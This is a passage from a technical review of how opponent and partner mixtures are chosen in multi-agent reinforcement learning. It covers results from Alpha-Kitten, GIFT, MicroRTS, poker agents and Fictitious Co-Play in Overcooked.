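Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *GIFT* that training against a stronger opponent can work better than training against the opponent used for testing. They trained a small language model on Tic-Tac-Toe against either Gemini-2.5-Flash or Qwen3-14B, then tested both versions in 100 games against Gemini. The version trained against Gemini won 46% of games, while the version trained against Qwen won 75%. Qwen was the stronger player, with a 66% success rate in its own games against Gemini.

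They repeated the comparison with *Who's the Spy*, a game in which four players describe a secret word and try to identify the one player whose word is different. Here the version trained against Gemini did better, 38% to 33%, but a five-point gap over 100 games could easily be luck.

Lyu and colleagues conclude that the choice of opponent matters mainly for the game the model trains on and has a relatively small effect on general ability. The results for *Who's the Spy* support this: average scores on four general tests were 36.1 after training against Gemini and 35.3 after training against Qwen. The gap was wider after Tic-Tac-Toe training, with averages of 29.6 for Gemini and 35.0 for Qwen, and the two versions scored 51% and 64% on a test of social reasoning. A poor choice of opponent may therefore also have reduced general ability somewhat.

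Lyu and colleagues did not test self-play, so their results cannot show whether a changing opponent would have been better than either fixed one. Their fixed opponents were also language models, which can vary their moves between games, so the learner may have seen more varied play than it would against a deterministic bot.

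## Alpha-Kitten: a minimum share of outside opponents

The agents in the last section met only one or a few fixed opponents. Many designers instead mix outside opponents with snapshots of the learner, and must decide how many games each group gets. *ALPHA-KITTEN* (Ananda Kumar, 2026) compared two recipes for training a card-game agent that differed only in whether they reserved at least 40% of opponent selections for outside opponents. Agents trained with this minimum did best against every outside test opponent but finished near the bottom of a playoff among trained agents.

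The game is the two-player version of Exploding Kittens. Each player starts with eight cards, and the other 35 form a draw pile that contains one Exploding Kitten. A player who draws it loses unless they hold a Defuse card. Other cards let a player skip a draw, cancel the opponent's move or make the opponent take extra turns. Neither player sees the other's hand or the order of the pile, and luck decides many games. The agents receive 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, with no reward before the game ends.

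### Five recipes

In the first of two training stages, Ananda Kumar trained five agents, each with a different learning algorithm, against a player that moves at random. In the second, a new network learned to imitate a set of teachers and played 1.25 million games against a pool of frozen opponents. The pool began with fixed opponents, mostly saved versions of the first-stage agents. Kumar added a snapshot of the network every 10,000 games and never removed one, so the pool held more than 120 snapshots by the end.

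| Recipe | Teachers | Fixed opponents in the pool | Minimum share of draws for them |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Five algorithms and a rule-based bot | 30, varied | None |
| A-plus | Same as A | Same as A | 40% |
| B-grpo | Six versions of the GRPO agent | 26, all GRPO | None |
| B-ppo | Six versions of the PPO agent | 26, all PPO | None |
| D | None (random starting weights) | 1, the random player | None |

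Each recipe ran twice, once with PPO and once with GRPO, an algorithm that compares each game's result with the average of a block of games against the same opponent. The names B-grpo and B-ppo refer to the teachers, not to the algorithm used in the second stage. The teachers' saved versions count as outside opponents because they are not past versions of the learner, but they are not fully independent of it, since it began by imitating some of them.

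### How a 40% floor became a 60% share

The training program picks an opponent and keeps it for 64 games. In A-plus, it draws only from outside opponents with probability 0.4, and otherwise from the whole pool. In either case, it picks by weight 70% of the time and uniformly the other 30%. An opponent's weight is x(1 − x), where x is the learner's average score in its last 50 games against that opponent. This is the version of prioritized sampling that favors even matches.

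Let r be the probability that a draw from the whole pool lands on an outside opponent. The total share of games against outside opponents is then

0.4 + 0.6 · r

The share would equal 40% only if r were zero. If every opponent in the pool were equally likely, r would fall slowly as snapshots accumulated.

| Games played | Snapshots in the pool | Outside share without a floor (A) | Outside share with the floor (A-plus) |
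|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10 | 75% | 85% |
| 300,000 | 30 | 50% | 70% |
| 600,000 | 60 | 33% | 60% |
| 1,200,000 | 120 | 20% | 52% |

The weights lower these shares somewhat, because the learner beats most outside opponents easily. Suppose that late in training it wins 90% of games against each of the 30 outside opponents and 60% against each of 120 snapshots. The weights are then 0.09 and 0.24, which lowers r from 20% to 12% and the total share from 52% to 47%.

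Ananda Kumar logged the actual share and reports 57.6% (GRPO) and 60.0% (PPO) for the last tenth of A-plus's training. These figures are too high for the end of the run and look like running averages over all games played so far. The evidence comes from Recipe D. Its random player was one of about 120 opponents in the last tenth and should have played at most about 1% of the games, but its logged shares are 2.9% and 3.4%. An average that includes the first 10,000 games, when the random player was the only opponent, would be about that high. If so, A-plus played 58% to 60% of all its games against outside opponents, and about half in the second part of the run. The share ended well above 40% because unrestricted draws also landed on outside opponents, and those opponents made up most of the pool early on.

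Ananda Kumar's ratio divides games between outside opponents and snapshots, while the historical-opponent ratio, h, usually divides them between snapshots and the current agent. In all ten runs every opponent was frozen, so no agent played its current self. Snapshots took about 40% of games in A-plus, 70% in the two B recipes and 97% in D. These figures are values of h, but raising h here takes games from outside opponents, whereas in OpenAI Five it would have taken them from the current agent. A system that uses all three kinds of opponent needs two numbers to describe its mixture.

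### The trade-off

Ananda Kumar selected the strongest agents in rounds. Twenty saved versions of each recipe played one another, the best ten from each went into a group of 50, and the best 20 of those met in a playoff with 2,000 games per pair. An agent's playoff rank depends on how many opponents it beat in more than half of their games.

The 20 finalists also played 1,000 games each against the random player and the rule-based bot, and 200 against each of two language models, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Gemma-4-31B. The language models received the same information as the agents, translated into text, and chose from the same list of legal moves.

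| Recipe | Finalists | Outside share over the run | Language models' win rate against it | Its wins against random player | Its wins against rule-based bot | Average place in playoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-plus | 3 | 58–60% | 7.3% | 93.9% | 97.3% | 17.7 |
| B-grpo | 9 | 30–31% | 11.6% | 89.6% | 93.2% | 5.4 |
| D | 2 | 3% | 12.4% | 90.2% | 94.8% | 10.0 |
| B-ppo | 1 | 28–31% | 13.0% | 85.9% | 91.0% | 18.0 |
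| A | 5 | Not logged | 14.8% | 89.7% | 95.4% | 14.0 |

The comparison between A and A-plus is the most useful because only the floor differs. A-plus, which has the floor, won about 93% of its games against each language model, while A won 89% against Qwen and 82% against Gemma. The language models won about half as often against A-plus as against A. The average gap of 7.5 points is far more than luck in the test games would produce, and most of it comes from the games against Gemma.

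It is less clear how much the floor lowered the agents' rankings. A-plus agents finished 16th, 17th and 20th, but recipe A's agents were not near the top either. A's agents won 33% of their playoff matches, and A-plus agents won 26%. When Ananda Kumar ranked the same agents by a rating that counts games won, A averaged 10.8th place and A-plus 18.7th. The floor therefore seems to have lowered the agents by four to eight places, depending on the ranking, and much of the remaining gap to B-grpo has other causes.

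Apart from A-plus, the outside share does not predict the results. B-grpo and B-ppo had nearly the same share but the best and worst average places in the playoff. D, with a share of about 3%, did slightly better against the language models than A, whose share was probably near 30% because it used the same sampling rule as the B recipes. The difference is small enough to be luck in the test games, and the two recipes also had different starting weights and pools, but there is no sign that about ten times as much exposure to outside opponents helped A.

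The trade-off is also avoidable. The best B-grpo agent beat all 19 other finalists in the playoff and won 92.2% of its games against the language models, about the same as the A-plus agents. The other eight B-grpo finalists won between 86% and 90%. Across all 20 finalists, playoff rank was almost unrelated to results against the language models.

### Unfamiliar opponents or weak ones

Ananda Kumar suggests that an agent that mostly plays its own snapshots learns to beat strong players with a similar style, and that the playoff is full of such players. Fixed opponents play in very different ways, so they prepare an agent for styles it has not seen. Ananda Kumar says this explanation fits the results but was not tested by the experiment.

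Two of the four outside test opponents, the random player and the rule-based bot, are poor evidence for it because both were in A-plus's training pool. The restricted draws that ignored the weights would alone have given each of them about 5,000 training games. Only the language models were held out. A-plus scored four to five points higher than the best B-grpo agent against the two familiar opponents, but only about half a point higher against the language models.

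The explanation also fits poorly with the playoff, since agents from other recipes were unfamiliar to A-plus too. All 20 finalists came from the five GRPO runs. Each B-grpo finalist faced eight agents from its own run, and the later ones had probably trained against several of them as snapshots. Each A-plus finalist faced only two agents from its own run and 17 from other runs. If varied practice prepared A-plus for unfamiliar play in general, it should have helped in the playoff too.

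A simpler account is that A-plus became better at punishing weak play. Both language models are weak at this game. Qwen won exactly half its games against the random player, and Gemma won 66%. They also rarely used the strongest move, although the instructions stated the rule. The move is to answer an attack with another attack, which passes all the owed turns back and adds two more. It made up 31.9% of the trained agents' attacks, 3.7% of Gemma's and 0.6% of Qwen's, compared with about 6% under random play. In this respect the language models resemble the random player more than they resemble any finalist. Telling the two accounts apart would require a held-out opponent that is as strong as the finalists but plays differently.

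Leenders, Lindelauf and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games*, show that a test on held-out opponents can miss a large difference between agents if those opponents are too weak. They trained two agents for MicroRTS, a small strategy game, against the same mixture of scripted bots and snapshots. One was a plain PPO agent, and the other also received commands, such as which type of unit to build. Both agents won at least 96% of games against four of the six held-out opponents. Against the two strongest, the plain agent won 55% of games against one and 1% against the other, while the agent with commands won 97% and 34%.

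The plain agent also benefited from familiarity with its opponents. It won every game against the 2024 competition winner, which it had trained against, but barely half against a held-out bot that ranks two places lower. Leenders and colleagues trained each agent only once and used the same opponent mixture for both, so the experiment gives no evidence about which mixture is best.

It is less clear why the floor made A-plus lose its place in the playoff. One possible reason is the dilution that Patwa proposed for old snapshots, in which games against weak opponents take up training but teach little. GRPO may make this worse, because it rescales the results in every block to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. If the learner wins 60 of 64 games, each win counts +0.26 and each loss −3.87. The four losses, which may all be due to bad luck, then drive about as large an update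 as a block of evenly matched games.

Training results do not clearly support this. In the last tenth of the GRPO runs, A-plus won 79.5% of its games and A won 81.6%, so A-plus's opponents were not obviously easier for it. These rates overstate both agents' strength because the learner always moved first in training, and the first mover won 63.4% of games between the 50 agents in the earlier round. In the tests, the agents alternated who moved first, so each played half its games moving second, which it had never done in training. This mismatch applied to every recipe, but it may have changed the size or order of the gaps between them.

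### Recognizing the opponent

An agent that must play the same way against everyone has to compromise between opponents, as the learner in rock-paper-scissors did when its pool always played rock. Alpha-Kitten's agents are nearly in that situation. Their input reserves 96 numbers for a record of the opponent's play, but Ananda Kumar's program never fills them in. Nothing carries over from one game to the next, so an agent can't learn that it is facing a weak player.

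Poker researchers have long studied this compromise. *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* introduced the restricted Nash response, the method compared with self-play in the rock-paper-scissors example. The method's fixed opponent resembles A-plus's outside opponents, but A-plus otherwise played its own snapshots rather than a separate adversary. Ananda Kumar did not measure how exploitable the agents were, so it is unknown whether A-plus's compromise was a good one.

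An agent with a memory of its opponent may not need to compromise as much. Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026), in *AlphaExploitem*, trained poker agents against strong past versions, a wider range of older ones, and simple bots with obvious flaws, such as betting too often or folding too easily. The agent's network receives a record of all earlier hands against the current opponent. In Leduc hold'em, the agent won 1.10 big blinds per hand against the bots from training and 1.16 against 12 bots not used in training. An agent trained only against strong past versions won about 0.5. When Murgoci and colleagues hid the record of earlier hands from the first agent, its winnings fell to 0.54 and 0.52, so roughly half of them came from recognizing how the opponent played.

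This agent and the one trained without weak bots also both came close to breaking even against an equilibrium strategy, so training against flawed opponents did not seem to weaken it. But an equilibrium strategy does not exploit every mistake, and Murgoci and colleagues did not train adversaries to look for weaknesses. The 12 unfamiliar bots were also variations on the styles of the training bots, which made them an easier test than a language model. The experiment is better replicated than Alpha-Kitten's, with eight training runs per set-up, but it did not vary the share of games against the bots.

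### The missing ratio test

Ananda Kumar reports finding no earlier experiment that varied only the share of fixed opponents between runs and then measured strength separately against familiar opponents and several independent kinds of unfamiliar ones. The claim is narrow, since DeepMind had already varied AlphaStar's share of snapshots, though not of outside opponents. Patwa did not vary any share, and the painting game used the same random player for training and testing.

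Alpha-Kitten fills only part of the gap. It compares two settings of the floor, 0% and 40%, and the finalists used as evidence come from one GRPO run of each. Recipe A ran before Ananda Kumar added the log of opponent shares, so nobody can check how much the two runs actually differed in their exposure to outside opponents.

All ten runs used the same random seed. In *Territory Paint Wars*, runs that differed only in their seed ended up to 38 points apart, and a difference that large would hide the gap between A and A-plus. Repeating a run two or three times may not be enough. *CRAX* (2026) reports 20 runs in each of eight single-agent learning tasks. After three runs, the order of the methods was still unclear, and in two tasks the first three runs gave similar results by chance, but the next 17 gave different ones.

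Two settings are too few to establish Ananda Kumar's conclusion that the minimum share of outside opponents is a trade-off with no single best value. A minimum of 10% or 20% might have kept most of the gain against the language models with little loss in the playoff, or the gain might appear only when outside opponents play in more than half of all games.

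## Frozen past partners in cooperative games

In a cooperative game all players receive the same score, so a training partner never tries to exploit the learner's weaknesses. Self-play can still overfit, because the two copies of the agent settle on conventions that work only between them, and the agent then plays badly with unfamiliar partners, including humans. The best-known remedy is to train an agent only with frozen partners, most of them saved before they finished training.

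### How a pair settles on a convention

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, illustrate the problem with a small game. Two agents, red and blue, start on opposite sides of a grid and earn a reward while they stand on different green squares. One square is at the top and one at the bottom, equally far from both agents.

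Suppose red goes up with probability x and blue with probability y. They succeed with probability x(1 − y) + (1 − x)y, so going up instead of down changes red's chance of success by 1 − 2y. If blue goes up 40% of the time, red gains 0.2 by going up. Red then goes up more often, which gives blue more reason to go down, until red always goes up and blue always goes down. Play therefore converges instead of cycling as it does in rock-paper-scissors. As Jha and colleagues point out, neither agent then gains by changing its action alone, so self-play stops producing new experience.

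Another training run may settle on the reverse convention. If red from the first run meets blue from the second, both go up and earn nothing. If each convention emerges in half of all runs, half of the pairs drawn from different runs fail, although every agent does perfectly with its own partner. Researchers therefore measure cross-play, the score that agents from separate runs achieve together.

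Training with a varied set of frozen partners rewards an agent for adapting to each one. If half the partners go up and half go down, an agent that always picks the same square succeeds half the time, while one that watches its partner's first step and takes the other square succeeds almost every time. Unlike the learner in the rock-paper-scissors example, this second agent can tell its partners apart and adjust.

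### Fictitious Co-Play

In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) turned this idea into a training method called Fictitious Co-Play. They tested it in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a small kitchen. The cooks put three tomatoes in a pot, wait for the soup, put it in a dish and deliver it, and both receive the same reward. In one of the five kitchens, the floor forms a ring, and the cooks block each other unless they walk round it in the same direction.

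The first stage trains 32 agents separately by self-play, with different random starting weights, and saves three versions of each: the untrained network, the snapshot whose reward is closest to half the final reward, and the finished agent. In the second stage, a new agent trains with partners drawn at random from these 96 frozen versions, and only the new agent learns. The partners vary in their conventions because they come from separate runs, and in skill because they come from different points in training. Saving the snapshots requires no extra training, but the method still takes 33 training runs of a billion steps each to produce one agent.

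None of the partners is a past version of the new agent, so the historical-opponent ratio h, as defined for competitive games, is 0. All of them count as outside partners, although two thirds are past versions of other agents.

Strouse and colleagues compared Fictitious Co-Play with self-play, with a population of 32 agents that all learned together, and with an agent trained alongside a model that imitates human players. They tested each method with three groups of held-out partners: a second imitation model, built from human games that no agent had trained on; 60 new self-play agents at all three stages of training; and untrained networks. Fictitious Co-Play led to more deliveries than the other methods with every group.

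### Training without the earlier snapshots

Strouse and colleagues then repeated the training with only the 32 finished partners. They also varied the partners' network designs, with or without memory and with wide or narrow layers. The table shows the average number of deliveries per game over five training runs. The standard deviations are all 0.8 or less.

| Test partner | All three versions | Finished partners only | All three versions, varied networks | Finished partners only, varied networks |
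|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human players | 10.6 | 4.7 | 9.9 | 7.0 |
| New self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 11.1 | 8.6 |
| Untrained networks | 8.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 | 3.2 |

Leaving out the earlier versions cut deliveries with the human imitation by more than half. It also shrank the set from 96 partners to 32, but the smaller size doesn't explain the loss. In a separate comparison, Strouse and colleagues used only four self-play agents, each frozen at three stages, and the new agent still averaged 8.4 deliveries with the human imitation. In this game, training with those 12 partners at several skill levels worked better than training with 32 finished ones. Raising the number of self-play agents from four to 32 brought the average to 10.6, and 128 agents brought it to 10.8.

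Varied networks helped only when the earlier snapshots were missing, perhaps because the narrow networks played worse and so restored some of the lost range of skill.

Weak partners were useful here, unlike the untrained humanoids in the sumo experiments, because a helpless partner makes a game harder while a helpless opponent makes it easier. The agent has to do most of the work and get around someone who stands in its path. This is good practice for playing with people, who stood still for most of their time in Overcooked.

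The comparison removed the untrained and half-trained partners together, so it is unclear which of them mattered more. The last row also favours the full method, which had trained with untrained networks much like the ones in that row. It had also trained with partners much like many of those in the second row. The human imitation is the fairest of the three tests, because neither version of the method had trained with anything made from human games.

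### Tests with people

Strouse and colleagues also recruited 114 people online, who each played 20 one-minute games with a changing series of agents. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered significantly more soups than teams with any other agent, including the one trained without earlier snapshots. No humans took part in training, so the result is good evidence that the agent had learned more than the habits of its frozen partners.

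The agent trained with a human model was a weaker baseline than it sounds, because the human model learned from half of only five recorded games per kitchen. People also preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent to each of the others, but their preference for it over the agent trained with a human model was only just significant (p = 0.047).

The agents' habits help explain the scores. In kitchens with two pots, people and the Fictitious Co-Play agent used both about equally. The other agents strongly favoured one pot, which does no harm when their partner has the same habit.

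### Older versions of the learner as partners

*Behaviour-conditioned policies for cooperative reinforcement learning tasks* (Keurulainen, Westerlund and colleagues, 2021) uses earlier versions of the learner as weaker partners. In its game, two agents collect four items on an 11-by-11 grid, and then either agent must reach a final square. The learner trains with a copy of its current self for 3,000 iterations, then with frozen older versions for another 1,000, so h goes from 0 to 1.

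One network estimates from the partner's behavior whether the partner is a novice, an intermediate or a skilled player. A second network uses that estimate in choosing the agent's moves. The estimate matters because the agent should leave a nearby item to a skilled partner but fetch it itself when the partner is a novice.

The researchers tested the agent with partners from a separate population. It finished in 15.9 steps on average with skilled partners and 28.0 with novices. A single network with memory, which had to both judge the partner and choose moves, took 17.8 and 31.8 steps. Perfect play with a skilled partner takes 12.9 steps. The averages cover five training runs and differ by much more than the runs vary. Both designs trained with old versions, so the gap between them shows the value of a separate skill estimate. Keurulainen and colleagues did not train an agent with current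 copies alone, which would have shown what the old versions added.

### Unfamiliar positions

An unfamiliar partner may also cause problems just by leading the agent into positions it has never seen. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, tested this by training ten self-play agents per kitchen and pairing them with one another. In the ring kitchen, agents averaged 214 points with their own copies and 96 with the other agents. In Counter Circuit, a larger kitchen, they averaged 163 with copies and 59 with the others.

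The researchers then kept self-play but started each training game from a position saved during cross-play. Cross-play scores rose to 198 in the ring kitchen and 140 in Counter Circuit, even though no agent trained with a partner from another run. Much of what looked like a clash of conventions was therefore a failure to cope with unfamiliar positions. Fictitious Co-Play may work partly for the same reason, since a half-trained partner leaves plates and tomatoes in places where a fully trained one would not.

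Gessler and colleagues then designed kitchens in which familiarity is not enough, because only one cook can see the recipe and has to communicate it. They compared four methods in six such kitchens. Fictitious Co-Play had the best cross-play score in four and the worst in two, but it never averaged more than 46 points, whereas self-play agents scored at least 145 with copies of themselves. The researchers used a fairly small set of partners and suggest that a larger one might help. But some of these kitchens require two strangers to work out a new signal during the game, and practice with partners whose signals never change gives an agent little reason to learn how.

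Jha and colleagues trained an agent by self-play in a huge number of randomly generated kitchens instead of using a set of partners. A Fictitious Co-Play agent trained in one kitchen scored zero in 100 new ones, which suggests that it had learned sequences of moves tied to particular positions. In a study with 80 people and two kitchens, the agent trained in many kitchens also did better than the Fictitious Co-Play agent, even though it had not trained in those two kitchens and the Fictitious Co-Play agent had. All the methods trained for 3 billion steps. Another self-play method, which adds random moves to the partner's play, scored highest, and it had also trained in the test kitchens.

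Training in many kitchens does not fully replace training with varied partners. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) combined the two in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*. They trained six self-play agents across many kitchens, froze early, middle and late versions of each, and trained a new agent with these frozen partners, also across many kitchens. With 73 human partners, the new agent scored higher than agents trained with Fictitious Co-Play or with self-play across kitchens. In a simpler game with new partners and new layouts, self-play across layouts earned about half as much as the combined method.

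Zhang and colleagues also found that a simple classifier could predict, from the new agent's internal state, whether its partner was an early, middle or late version. The classifier became more accurate as the game went on. The agent also adapted its behaviour to its partner's skill. In one position, it usually put its onion in the nearest pot when its partner was well trained, expecting the partner to fill the other. With a poorly trained partner, it preferred to finish the soup in the other pot, so that at least one would cook. These results are direct evidence that an agent can learn to recognise a partner's skill by training with frozen snapshots. Zhang and colleagues did not repeat the training without the early and middle versions, so the snapshots' contribution to the score is unknown.

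### Partners from a different procedure

Many tests use new partners made in the same way as the training partners. For example, *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) trains an agent with 16 partners, some of them unfinished snapshots, and tests it with 16 others made by the same procedure. Such a test can show only that the agent has not memorised individual partners.

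Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026), in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, tested a version of Fictitious Co-Play in a game where two players land a spacecraft together, one controlling the main engine and the other the side thrusters. They froze partners at three skill levels from each of 15 runs, which made 45 partners. Over ten training runs, the agents trained with these partners averaged 280.1 points with new partners from the same procedure and 232.6 with partners from three other procedures, a drop far larger than chance would produce.

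Some of the drop comes from harder partners rather than overfitting. One of the three groups contained agents with human-like reaction delays and limited perception, and every method scored worst with them. The published averages imply that Fictitious Co-Play scored about 183 with this group and about 258 with the other two. The delayed partners therefore account for about two thirds of the drop, partly because they are hard to work with. The gap between 280 and 258 is better evidence of dependence on the training procedure.

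Simmons and colleagues also trained an agent with 45 delayed partners instead of snapshots. It scored about the same as the Fictitious Co-Play agent when both played with partners from procedures that neither had trained with. In a pilot with 20 participants, the delayed partners played more like people than the snapshots did. They have not yet tested the agents with human partners but plan a study with 100 people.

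Fictitious Co-Play has also performed well compared with newer methods designed to improve on it. *JaxAHT* (2026) compared seven ways of producing training partners, tuning each one and giving them equal training budgets. The test partners included scripted players, trained agents and, in some games, models derived from human play. Fictitious Co-Play was among the three strongest methods overall, each of which was best on at least one of five tasks. *JaxAHT* suggests that earlier comparisons may have favoured newer methods because they controlled computation less strictly. Fictitious Co-Play may have benefited from the test set, which included ordinary self-play agents, the same kind of partner it trains with.
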